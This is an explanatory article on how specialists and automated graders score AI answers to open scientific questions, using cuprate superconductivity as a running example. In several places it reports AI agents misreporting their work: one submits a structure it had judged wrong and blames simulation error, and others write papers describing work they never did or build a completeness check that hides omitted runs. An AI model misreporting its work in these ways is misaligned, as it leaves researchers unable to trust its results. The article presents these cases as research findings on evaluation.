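# Expert grading of open-ended scientific reasoning by AI, and how it compares with automated scoring

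## Scientific questions without an answer key

In expert grading of AI, specialists read an AI system's answer to a scientific question and judge how good it is. Researchers use this method when they have no answer key, either because the field has not settled the question or because a good answer runs to several paragraphs and could take many forms. Specialists are scarce and slow, so researchers also build programs to grade in their place, and must then check whether those programs grade as the specialists would.

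*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which physicists graded AI systems' answers to questions about high-temperature superconductivity. One question, "At what level of doping does the Lifshitz transition occur in LSCO?", can be scored against an answer key, but another, "What is the evidence supporting the quantum critical point scenario of cuprates?", cannot. Cuprates are copper-oxide compounds that carry current without resistance at much higher temperatures than ordinary superconductors, though still only when very cold.

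LSCO, or lanthanum strontium copper oxide (La2−xSrxCuO4), is one of them. Doping it means replacing some of the lanthanum with strontium, which removes electrons from the copper-oxide layers; x measures how much is replaced. Electrons in a metal fill the available states up to a limit, and the Fermi surface is the boundary between filled and empty states in the space of electron momenta. As x rises, this surface switches from enclosing a pocket of empty states (holes) to enclosing a pocket of filled ones, a change in topology called the Lifshitz transition. Physicists can map the Fermi surface with photoemission, in which light knocks electrons out of the material and a detector records their energy and direction. *Differentiated roles of Lifshitz transition on thermodynamics and superconductivity in La2-xSrxCuO4* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used this method on thin films and put the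 transition at x between 0.206 and 0.214, with an error of 0.01.

A grader can check the doping given for the Lifshitz transition in LSCO, but someone must first decide which values to accept. The review *Electronic structure of quantum materials studied by angle-resolved photoemission spectroscopy* (2020) gives about 0.22, while *Charge density waves in cuprate superconductors beyond the critical doping* (2020) places the transition near 0.19. The transition also affects the Hall effect, a sideways voltage that appears when current flows through a magnetic field. In *Transport properties and doping evolution of the Fermi surface in cuprates*, Klebel-Knobloch, Tabiś and colleagues (2023) trace the odd behaviour of the Hall signal in LSCO to the transition, and they cite reports of negative values in thin films at dopings of 0.32 and above. Someone who used the sign of that signal to locate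 the transition would give a much higher number. A usable answer key would therefore state the method and the tolerance, for instance "about 0.21 by photoemission; accept 0.19 to 0.22".

The other question has no such entry. At a quantum critical point, a material at absolute zero passes continuously from one phase to another as something other than temperature, here the doping, changes. In the cuprates, the relevant phase is the pseudogap, in which part of the Fermi surface is missing even above the superconducting temperature. In the quantum critical point scenario, the pseudogap ends at such a point, hidden beneath the superconducting region of the phase diagram, and fluctuations around it account for much of the materials' strange behaviour.

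One piece of evidence is a peak in the specific heat, the heat a sample needs to warm by one degree. In *Thermodynamic signatures of quantum criticality in cuprates*, Michon, Girod and colleagues (2018) used magnetic fields to suppress superconductivity in two close relatives of LSCO. The electrons' share of the specific heat, divided by temperature, peaked at the doping where the pseudogap ends. At that doping, it kept growing as the logarithm of 1/T while the sample cooled. The team read both results as classic signs of a quantum critical point. In *Normal state specific heat in the cuprates La2-xSrxCuO4 and Bi2+ySr2-x-yLaxCuO6+δ*, Girod, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2021) confirmed a broad peak near a doping of 0.19 in LSCO itself.

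Zhong and colleagues instead attribute the peak in LSCO to the Lifshitz transition, where electron states bunch together in energy and raise the specific heat. Michon's group had rejected this explanation for their own compounds because they calculated that disorder and the coupling between layers would flatten the peak. Zhong's group used newly measured properties of the Fermi surface, treated disorder as negligible, and calculated a peak of the right height at the right doping without a quantum critical point. They allow that a further rise below 2 kelvin in the sister compounds might be a sign of one. *Empirical case for two pseudogaps in cuprate superconductors* (2019) suggests that a nearby structural change and the magnetism of the rare-earth atoms may also contribute to the peak in those compounds. How much credit an answer earns for citing the specific-heat peak thus depends partly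 on which of these papers the grader finds convincing. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, describe claims of this sort as having "no clear benchmark for correctness".

### The vocabulary of grading

An *answer key* is a list of correct answers settled before grading begins, such as the entry for LSCO above. An *open-ended response* is a free-text answer, such as three paragraphs on what the specific-heat peak means. It has no single correct wording and can be good or bad in several ways. Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025) describe *EAIRA*, a method for testing AI research assistants that uses multiple-choice questions for factual recall and open responses for reasoning. They warn that free text is slow to analyse and open to subjective interpretation.

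A *contested question* is one on which competent specialists currently disagree. Whether a question is contested does not depend on the form of its answer. "Does the pseudogap end at a quantum critical point?" is contested, although it can be answered in one word. "Explain how doping changes the Fermi surface of LSCO" requires a free-text answer, but specialists would broadly agree on what that answer should include.

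An *expert grader* is a person with research experience in the field who grades a model's response. For example, a physicist who has measured specific heat in cuprates might grade a chatbot's answer on that topic. The physicist may use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, with or without points. One criterion might be "presents more than one viewpoint where the field disagrees: 0, 1 or 2 points".

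*Pointwise grading* scores one response on a scale. The superconductivity panel graded this way, giving 2 for good, 1 for ok and 0 for bad (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026, *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*). *Pairwise grading* means choosing the better of two responses, as when the physicist reads answers A and B and picks B. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a work on grading students' mathematics, associates pairwise grading with collecting preferences and pointwise grading with uses that need an absolute judgment, such as feedback to a student. A pairwise choice of B doesn't show whether B is good, and a pointwise score of 1 may mean different things to different graders.

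An *automated grader* is any program that scores responses without a person. One example is a short script that searches a response for a number between 0.19 and 0.22. This might be good enough for the LSCO question, but it would be useless for the question about the quantum critical point. The research organisation RAND describes the evaluation of open-ended tasks as a choice between naive metrics of this kind and costly human grading. Much of the recent work on automated graders tries to avoid that choice by using language models.

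An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade another model's response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two sample prompts. One tells the judge to analyse a response step by step and then score it from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and the other tells it to compare two responses. The prompt can also include a reference answer, which helps with factual questions whose answers the judge may not know, or a rubric, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes as an attempt to reduce bias and make the decisions more consistent.

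Developers train a *reward model* on human preferences to score responses. They start from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, and adjust the model until that one tends to score higher. The trained model is a function R(q, a) that takes a question q and an answer a and returns a single number, usually with no explanation. It might score two answers about the quantum critical point 1.7 and 0.4, and comparing those numbers gives a pairwise verdict.

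According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), the practical difference between LLM judges and reward models is where their criteria come from. An LLM judge gets its criteria from the prompt, so one judge can be used for many tasks, but its output may change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the responses, or chance. A reward model gets its criteria from its training data. If the people who compared the training responses preferred confident prose, the model will tend to score confident prose highly, whether or not the physics is correct.

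### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistently repeated or independent grading gives the same result. *Validity* is how well a grade measures what its users want it to measure, such as sound reasoning. In an invented example that shows the difference, two graders, X and Y, score the soundness of the reasoning in five responses from 0 to 2.

| Response | Grade the reasoning deserves | Grader X | Grader Y |
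|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 |

X and Y give the same grade to all five responses, so their grading is perfectly reliable. But none of the five gets the grade it deserves, which makes the grading worthless as a measure of reasoning. Perhaps both reward length, since C is the longest response. The average grade would not reveal the error either, because it is 1.0 in every column.

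If one grader gives a response a 2 and another gives it a 0, at least one of them must be wrong. Graders who often disagree therefore cannot all be measuring soundness accurately, though agreement would not show that they are. On a contested question, however, the response may have no single correct grade, and both graders may have defensible reasons.

Nobody has the column of deserved grades for a contested question; if they did, they could grade from it directly. Researchers can calculate agreement from the grades alone, but they have to argue for validity on other grounds. The invented case is plausible. Two physicists who both accept the quantum critical reading of the specific-heat peak might both give full marks to an answer that cites the peak and leaves out the rival explanation. A panel drawn from both camps would probably agree less often, but its grades might well be better. Evaluation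 standards are still new even where an answer key exists. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the American standards agency invited comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### Conclusion, argument and account of the debate

Validity also depends on what the grader is asked to judge. Suppose a model writes: "LSCO has a quantum critical point near a doping of 0.19, because its electronic specific heat peaks there, and the field now accepts this." The sentence has three parts that should be graded separately: a conclusion (there is a quantum critical point), an argument for it (the peak) and an account of the debate (the field accepts it). Specialists disagree about the conclusion, so a grader can't mark it right or wrong without taking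 a side. The argument is weak even if the conclusion is true, because it ignores the other known way to get a peak. The account of the debate is wrong. In *Evolution of spin excitations in superconducting La2-xCaxCuO4-δ*, Hameed, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the nature of the quantum critical point "hotly debated" and note a recent challenge to the figure of 0.19.

An ordinary answer key covers only the conclusion, so a response could give 0.21 for the Lifshitz transition, explain it with nonsense, and still earn full marks. Graders may want to judge the steps even in mathematics, where the final answer is often beyond dispute. *RealMath-Eval* points out that missing steps and partial credit matter when graders score a whole solution against a rubric.

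The account of the debate is unusual because a grader can check it against the literature even when nobody can check the physics. Cheng and colleagues treat reconstructing the debate as a separate problem. They had language models score superconductivity papers from 0 to 5 for their support of each of nine candidate mechanisms, to recover what the community believes and how that has changed. They also caution that a mechanism with few supporting papers is not necessarily wrong, which is a good reason to grade the account of the debate separately from the conclusion.

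Accounts of a debate also go out of date. *The remarkable underlying ground states of cuprate superconductors* (2018) called the evidence for a quantum critical point compelling but noted that a diverging length scale had not been observed. Near such a point, the distance over which the electrons' arrangement stays correlated should grow without limit. In February 2026, Huang, Mou and colleagues reported that behaviour in LSCO in *Quantum critical behavior of cuprate superconductors observed by inelastic X-ray scattering*. An answer that listed the observation as missing would have been fair in January but incomplete in March, so the grader needs to know when the answer was written.

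Experts who grade a model's argument are grading its text, and a high grade is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. The model may reach a conclusion first and produce the reasons afterwards. One of the systems that Guo and colleagues tested did this by design with its figures. It wrote a response from retrieved passages, and the software then searched for the five figures closest to the question and the finished response. A physicist can still judge whether those figures support the answer, but they played no part in producing it.

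### Experts against experts, and programs against experts

Research on expert grading relies on two comparisons. Researchers measure how much experts agree when they independently grade the same responses, and how closely an automated grader's scores match experts' scores when both grade the same responses.

Experts' grades have to be compared with each other before a program's grades are compared with theirs. Suppose two physicists give the same grade to 7 of 10 responses. A program that matches one of them on 7 is doing about as well as a colleague would, but one that matches that physicist on all 10 may be reproducing personal habits along with good judgment. If the two physicists had agreed on all 10, the program's 7 would look poor. Even a perfect match is only as accurate as the experts' grades. A program that reproduced the grades of X and Y exactly would still be wrong about all five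 responses.

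## Deciding which questions need an expert grader

Specialists' time is scarce, so it makes sense to have them grade only the responses that can't be graded without them. Researchers can find these responses by working through three checks in order.

Researchers should first ask whether someone can compute the answer, measure it or verify it by machine. If so, a program with an answer key can grade the response. This group includes proofs that a computer can check line by line and predictions that an experiment will settle. For other questions, specialists may still be able to list things that every good response must contain or get right. An LLM judge or a trained non-specialist can then check each response against the list. When no list captures what matters, an expert has to read the response. If specialists broadly agree on the answer, any competent expert can grade it. If they don't,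 researchers need graders from more than one side, who should grade the argument and the account of the debate separately from the conclusion.

| Check, in order | Example | Grader if yes |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone compute, measure or machine-check the answer? | At what doping does the Lifshitz transition occur in LSCO? | A program with an answer key |
| Can specialists list conditions that every good response must meet? | Explain how doping changes the Fermi surface of LSCO | An LLM judge or trained person with the specialists' list, and experts to spot-check |
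| Do competent specialists agree on the answer? | Would that explanation help a new graduate student? | Any competent expert |
| None of the above | Does the specific-heat peak point to a quantum critical point? | Experts from the competing camps |

One response may need more than one grader, since a program that can confirm a number can't judge the explanation around it. Researchers should therefore repeat the checks for each aspect of the response they want to grade.

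### Experts write the answer keys

Grading with an answer key still relies on expert judgement. An expert makes that judgement once, in advance, so any mistake in it carries over into every later score.

When Rein and colleagues built GPQA in 2023, they tested its answer key on people. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field chose the key's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields chose it 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

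Non-experts scored 34%, which shows that they could not have checked this key. The experts' 65% is harder to interpret, because an expert can miss a question by making a slip, by not knowing that part of the field, or because the key is wrong. GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset, contains the 198 questions that both independent experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. When two specialists separately reach the question writer's answer, their agreement is good evidence for it. But this selection rule also tends to remove contested questions, so a high score on Diamond is a poor guide to how a model handles a scientific dispute.

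A less thorough check let more errors through in a larger benchmark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 questions from specialists around the world, accepting only those that leading models failed. This selects for hard questions, but also for questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and the question gets in. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

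FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions using AI analysis and human review. It found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answers to 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of them, and blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail. It then released a smaller, vetted set.

Phan and colleagues, who made the benchmark, responded by running their own check and revising their paper. They estimated an expert disagreement rate of 18% on a subset of questions in biology, chemistry and health. When they let a single dissenting expert count against a question, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty. Even at 18%, if all the disputed answers were wrong, a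 model that answered every question correctly would score 82% on that subset.

Conflicting papers may mean that an entry in the answer key is wrong, or that the question is contested. A contested question should never have had an answer key, since no corrected entry would help. An audit of the key should separate the two cases, because the test's makers can correct a wrong entry but have to remove a contested question or send it to expert graders.

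### What checkable problems can and cannot cover

*CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) takes grading with an answer key about as far as it can go in a research field. An international panel of physicists wrote 50 problems in condensed-matter theory, which explains how large numbers of interacting particles produce effects such as superconductivity. They aimed for problems that a strong graduate student or research assistant could solve, and each problem had to have one verifiable answer. The panel refined the problems by testing them on four models and seeing where the models failed. This creates the same risk as in Humanity's Last Exam, but if all four models failed a problem, a second panel member had to review its solution before it could enter the benchmark.

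The answers are numbers, formulas, choices from a list, or expressions built from quantum operators. Operators need special care because the order of multiplication matters and two correct expressions can look quite different. The grading program uses the rules of operator algebra to rewrite the model's expression and the author's in a standard order, then tests whether they are equivalent. It grades only the final answer and gives no partial credit. Pan and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that a result must be entirely right for other researchers to build on it.

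In 2025 the best of 17 models, GPT-5, solved 30% of the problems, and the average was 11.4%. Those models are now out of date, but anyone can run the same test on a newer one and compare the scores directly, without finding a new panel or worrying that it grades more harshly than the old one. That is a large gain in repeatability. (It isn't quite complete. The program failed to read the answers to a few problems, and people graded those.)

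A question with a fixed answer can also test judgement if the answer key includes part of the reasoning. In one problem, the model has to decide whether a self-propelled particle violates the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which links a system's response to a small push with its spontaneous fluctuations. Two of the four options are "yes" and two are "no", each with a reason attached. The correct option is "no" with the reason that the particle settles into the Boltzmann distribution, the usual one for a system in equilibrium. A model that picks "no" because the motion is reversible in time gets no marks.

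This works only when the author already knows the right reason and can list plausible wrong ones. The question about evidence for the quantum critical point is unsuitable for such a benchmark, because answering it well requires selecting and weighing evidence and reporting the objections. Venugopalan and Kim describe CMT-Benchmark as a more rigorous evaluation than their own expert-graded study of superconductivity. It tests correctness more rigorously, but it leaves out the open questions that the superconductivity panel was assembled to grade.

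### Right answers from bad reasoning

A model can also reach the correct answer without sound reasoning. On a four-option question, random guessing is right a quarter of the time. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati points to models that were trained on nonsensical reasoning steps and still produce right answers.

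*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI agents use evidence. An agent is a language model that can repeatedly call tools, such as a simulator or a laboratory instrument. The team, led by Kevin Jablonka in Jena and N. M. Anoop Krishnan in Delhi, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in an unknown solution. The team used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each with two simple scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that passes messages between a model and its tools.

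The researchers then examined 619 of the traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and linked the steps that depended on each other. Evidence counted as ignored if it had no link to any later judgement, which happened at least once in 68% of the traces. The agent made a claim that it never tested in 53% of the traces, and revised a belief after evidence against it in only 26%.

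In one trace, an agent was working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum. It simulated the spectrum of its preferred candidate and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three. The agent wrote that the candidate must be wrong, but submitted that structure anyway and attributed the mismatch to simulation error.

The rate of ignored evidence was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a known procedure, and lowest, at 60%, in tasks that called for hypotheses. Yet the agents did best on the procedural tasks, coming close to full marks in some, so good results and ignored evidence often went together. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scoring only the outcome can't detect such failures, and that nobody knows how reliable such an agent will be on a new problem. But some of the ignored evidence may have been harmless, since an agent that follows a sound recipe may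 have little need to respond to every intermediate result. The label alone doesn't show whether ignoring the evidence was harmless, but a chemist who knows the procedure could judge that.

The study's set-up had other limits. The agents had only 20 to 40 model calls per task and carried nothing over between tasks, and the team did not test more elaborate scaffolds. The three models date from 2024 and 2025. One of them also labelled the traces, although human experts who checked 25 traces agreed with its labels 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

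Running an agent several times on the same task is an inexpensive way to catch some lucky answers. In the hardest domains, the chance that an agent would succeed on every one of four to six attempts fell below 5%. A researcher who sees one correct answer in such a domain should run the agent again before asking an expert to study its reasoning. Repeated runs won't expose a bad method that gives the right answer every time, so someone has to read the trace to catch that.

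### Why the UK institute uses long-form tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, looked beyond short questions because it wanted to know whether a model could help a person carry out a scientific procedure. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink argue that short questions test what a model knows but not whether it can plan a long experiment. Specialists also tend to invent these questions for the test, so the knowledge tested may not be what holds a real user back. A single score for all of biology can also hide a narrow area in which a model is already very capable.

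The best evidence would come from an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others with only the internet. The institute has run several, but they are slow and expensive, so it uses long-form tasks as a compromise. The model writes step-by-step instructions that would take an expert several hours to write and are usually more than 3,000 tokens (word fragments) long. An LLM judge scores them from 0 to 10, using levels defined by specialists. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it, and a score of 5 or more means the plan is feasible.

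One task is to alter the genes in a petunia's chloroplasts so that the plant resists a pesticide without spreading the change through its pollen. Several approaches could work, so there can't be an answer key, but every workable plan has to get certain things right. The judge rated 86% of the plans from o1-preview, a 2024 model, as feasible.

Human experts then graded a small sample of the plans that the judge had called feasible, drawn from all the models, and downgraded more than 70% of them. Many of these plans proposed a generic vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene, when the rubric required them to name a specific one. The experts used the same rubric as the judge but read it more strictly. Pencharz and colleagues point out that either side could be at fault, and that the specialists should drop the requirement if naming the vector doesn't affect whether the experiment works.

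A list of conditions can also be too narrow. If a plan takes a valid route that the specialists didn't think of, the judge will mark it down. The judge can't check facts, so a confident false statement may pass. A written plan also doesn't show whether a model could help when an experiment goes wrong in the lab.

### Conditions for a follow-up paper

The most ambitious use of necessary conditions so far applies them to whole research papers. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields from quantum computing to plasma physics. Nobody had published these follow-ups, so there were no results to compare with, but the scientists could say what a successful follow-up would have to do.

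An AI model turned the scientists' wishes into a task description and two rubrics, and the scientists made 112 corrections. One task was to find a better strategy for choosing the next measurement in an experiment. Success originally meant improving on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The final version required the new method to match the accuracy of two older ones with at most half the measurements, on at least four of the five functions. The agents saw all the conditions before they started.

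Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit and up to five chances to return to their work. An LLM judge, GPT-6-Astra, graded each of the 135 submissions four times for integrity (whether the paper describes the work honestly), completeness (whether all the required files are there) and sufficiency (whether the submission meets the scientist's standard). No submission met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity. In 90 of them the paper didn't match its own code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper described work that the agent hadn't done.

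The zero is partly due to strict scoring, since a submission fails if it misses a single item. Each paper had about 18 integrity items, and an agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would meet all 18 only about 40% of the time. Some failures were also clerical, as 128 submissions had missing or inadequate files, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items in a category, the best agent, also GPT-6-Astra, reached the scientists' standard on 4 of its 15 papers. But the scoring rule doesn't explain why 83 of the 135 submissions missed scientific targets that the scientists had set.

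Conditions like these catch faults that a reader of the finished paper would probably miss. One agent planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completeness check from the same faulty list, so the check showed 41 out of 41 runs finished. The omission is visible only when the list is compared with the original plan.

However, an agent can fail an integrity check without having made up its results. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions back to the agents' files. They found 53 claims without proper support, but in 47 of these the number was in the files and belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or the older method the new one was supposed to beat. They also had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 submissions, and it passed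 12 on integrity where the original judge had passed 6. Although the scientists had fixed the conditions in advance, whether a paper met them still depended on which judge checked. Both judges ranked the agents' developers in the same order, which eases the worry about GPT-6-Astra grading its own work.

To find out what the conditions missed, Lee's team gave each scientist three of the AI-written papers, without saying which agent had produced them, and split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms. The counts below are calculated from the team's reported percentages.

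| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by a condition | Covered, and the judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it near the quality or impact of your own paper? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The conditions worked as the scientists intended, at least on papers that fell short. No submission passed, so the comparison can't show whether the judge would correctly identify one that deserved to. Together, the conditions and the judge detected fewer than half of the criticisms about quality and impact.

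Some of the missed criticisms concerned the writing, such as one scientist's complaint that the papers "do not tell a story". Another concerned the argument in a paper by an agent that had designed a new way to model the forces between atoms. The judge found that the paper met both conditions on how well it used earlier research, because it compared its method with many others. The scientist objected that these comparisons only summarised earlier work and never explained why the new method took the form it did. Both descriptions of the paper are accurate, but only the scientist's helps in judging the quality of its argument.

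Conditions also reflect the views of whoever writes them. In *Into the Unknown*, an author of the original paper wrote them, which is reasonable when the aim is to extend that paper. On a contested question, this would let one camp set the standard. Physicists from both camps could agree on a list that requires every answer to mention the specific-heat peak and both explanations of it, and an LLM judge could check answers against that list. But an answer can mention both explanations and still weigh them badly, and physicists from each camp would have to read the answer to judge that.

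## A full example: physicists grade answers on high-temperature superconductivity

The physicists who graded answers for Guo and colleagues work in a field whose central question, why electrons pair up in cuprates, is still disputed after forty years. In an ordinary superconductor, vibrations of the crystal draw electrons into pairs, and the pairs carry the current. Bathinda (2026), in *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors*, describes three schools of thought about cuprates. The first thinks that magnetic fluctuations pair the electrons. But the same electrons produce those fluctuations, which should therefore weaken as the electrons pair up. The second thinks that repulsion between electrons is enough, provided it depends strongly on the momentum they exchange, but its clear explanation of how this works applies only when the repulsion is weaker than in cuprates. The third credits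 superexchange, a magnetic coupling that favours opposite spins on neighbouring sites. A 2022 experiment supports this idea, but the idea is hard to extend to other families of superconductors that behave in similar ways.

Physicists also disagree about the pseudogap. *Pseudogap in hole doped cuprates* (Naqib and Islam, 2026) describes two broad classes of explanation. Either the electrons have already paired but the pairs are not yet moving in step, or the pseudogap is a separate kind of order that may compete with superconductivity. It is hard to tell which is right from measurements because, near the doping where superconductivity is strongest, the pseudogap appears only slightly above the superconducting temperature, and early signs of superconductivity mask it.

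### The panel, the papers and the grades

Twelve experts chose 15 review articles to represent the field. The research team collected the roughly 3,300 works these reviews cite and had Google's Gemini model separate the experimental papers from the theoretical ones. The resulting database held 1,726 experimental papers and reviews. The experts then wrote 67 questions.

The team put the questions to six systems in early December 2024. Four could search the web: ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Claude 3.5, Gemini Advanced 1.5 Pro and the AI search engine Perplexity. The other two, NotebookLM and a custom system, worked from the database. NotebookLM is a Google product that answers questions from documents the user supplies. The custom system found the passages most similar to the question and passed them to a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write the answer.

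The experts graded the answers in early 2025 without knowing which system had written them. Nine of them each took a subset of the questions and gave 0, 1 or 2 for each of four aspects:

- balanced perspective: whether the answer considers different scientific views
- factual comprehensiveness: whether it has depth and includes the relevant experiments
- succinctness: whether it is brief and clear
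- evidentiary support: whether it backs its claims with evidence and links to sources

Two experts graded the relevance of the images, which only Perplexity and the custom system regularly supplied. The team kept a grade only if the same expert had graded all six systems on that question and aspect. This rule was sensible because it stopped a system from scoring well merely because its graders were lenient.

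The rubric has no separate grade for accuracy or the quality of the argument. An expert who spotted a false statement could lower the score for evidence or completeness, or mention it in a comment, but the scores don't show how often that happened.

The panel also had close ties to the database. Its members had helped write at least four of the 15 reviews, so some experts were grading answers drawn from papers they had chosen or cited themselves. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and the experts probably chose good papers. But the overlap may have favoured the two systems that used the database, especially in the grades for evidence.

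### What counts as evidence for a quantum critical point?

The panel's question about the quantum critical point shows what the experts were looking for. NotebookLM and the custom system received it with requests to rely on experimental references, link to them, and answer concisely. The panel's own answer had ten lines of evidence.

*The remarkable underlying ground states of cuprate superconductors*, one of the 15 reviews, explains the main kinds. Two are Michon and colleagues' specific-heat results: a peak at the doping where the pseudogap ends, and a logarithmic rise on cooling. Another is how electrical resistivity changes with temperature. In a conventional metal at low temperature, the temperature-dependent part of the resistivity grows with the square of the temperature. In Nd-LSCO, which is LSCO that contains neodymium, the resistivity near the critical doping instead falls linearly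 with temperature from about 80 kelvin down towards absolute zero.

Other measurements suggest that the number of mobile charge carriers changes abruptly at that doping. *Linear-T resistivity and change in Fermi surface at the pseudogap critical point* (2008) used the Hall effect to estimate this number and found that it differed by 1.0 ± 0.2 per copper atom between dopings of 0.20 and 0.24. A change in the shape of the Fermi surface could in principle also alter the Hall signal, so physicists look for confirmation in other measurements, such as thermopower, the voltage that a temperature difference produces. *Thermopower across the phase diagram of the cuprate La1.6-xNd0.4SrxCuO4* (2020) reports a sudden jump in thermopower at the critical doping, which also points to a change in the number of carriers. Just below that doping, the material conducts both electricity and heat about five times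 less well at the lowest temperatures.

The table compares this evidence with the answers from the two systems that used the database.

| Evidence in the review | NotebookLM | Custom system |
|---|---|---|
| Specific heat peaks at the critical doping | Included | Included |
| Specific heat divided by temperature rises logarithmically on cooling | Included | Included |
| Resistivity follows a straight line towards absolute zero | Included | Included |
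| Hall effect points to a loss of carriers | Mentions a change in the Hall effect, but not the loss | Mentions a change, but only in electron-doped cuprates |
| Thermopower confirms the loss | Missing | Missing |
| Electrical and heat conduction both fall about fivefold | Missing | Missing |

The experts complained that the answers left out key references on quantum criticality that were in the database. Those papers didn't use the term "quantum critical point", and a program that looks for similar wording will tend to miss such papers even when a physicist would know that their measurements bear on the question.

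Two of the reference lists also contained duplicates. The custom system cited the journal version and the preprint of Michon's paper as separate sources, and took all five of its figures from those two versions. NotebookLM listed one paper twice among its 12 references.

NotebookLM also offered evidence that the slope of the resistivity matches the "Planckian limit", a scattering rate set only by temperature and fundamental constants. *Thermopower across the phase diagram of the cuprate La1.6-xNd0.4SrxCuO4* calls this limit universal in cuprates, but others are sceptical, as the title of *Planckian relaxation delusion in metals* (2020) shows. Experts might therefore disagree about whether to give credit for including this evidence or deduct marks.

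Both answers did say the case was unsettled. The custom system's answer noted that nobody had seen magnetic correlations grow without limit in hole-doped cuprates, which was a fair objection in 2024. NotebookLM's answer suggested that the critical point might involve a hidden kind of order. That is a serious possibility, since *Linear in Temperature Resistivity and Associated Mysteries* (2019), another of the panel's reviews, accepts quantum criticality but links it to a transition other than antiferromagnetism.

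Neither answer gave another explanation for the specific-heat peak, although several exist. One is the Lifshitz transition. Another comes from *Specific heat maximum as a signature of Mott physics* (2019), whose calculations produce a peak at the end point of an abrupt transition above absolute zero, similar to the point where the difference between liquid water and steam disappears. But the question was only about supporting evidence, so an expert could reasonably have given full marks for balance to an answer that left them out.

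The instructions also made a perfect score difficult, because the experts graded both completeness and succinctness, and a full account of ten lines of evidence is hard to write concisely. NotebookLM's answer was more than twice as long as the custom system's. Whether that made it better depends on how much a reader values completeness relative to succinctness.

### Scores and comments

NotebookLM scored highest for balance, completeness and evidence. The two published accounts differ on its succinctness. The preprint describes it as marginally better than the web systems, while Venugopalan and Kim call it the least succinct of the six. Its answer on the quantum critical point makes the second description easier to believe.

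To test the differences, Guo's team used the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares every grade of one system with every grade of another. Suppose system A received 2, 2 and 1, and system B received 1, 1 and 0. Of the nine pairs, A's grade is higher in seven and equal in two. A tie counts as half, so U is 8. If the systems were equally good, U would be about 4.5. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the grades of both systems came from the same distribution.

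These are the p-values for NotebookLM against each of the other systems:

| Compared with | Balance | Completeness | Succinctness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Perplexity | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| Claude | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.011 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gemini Advanced | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.033 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| Custom system | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.25 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

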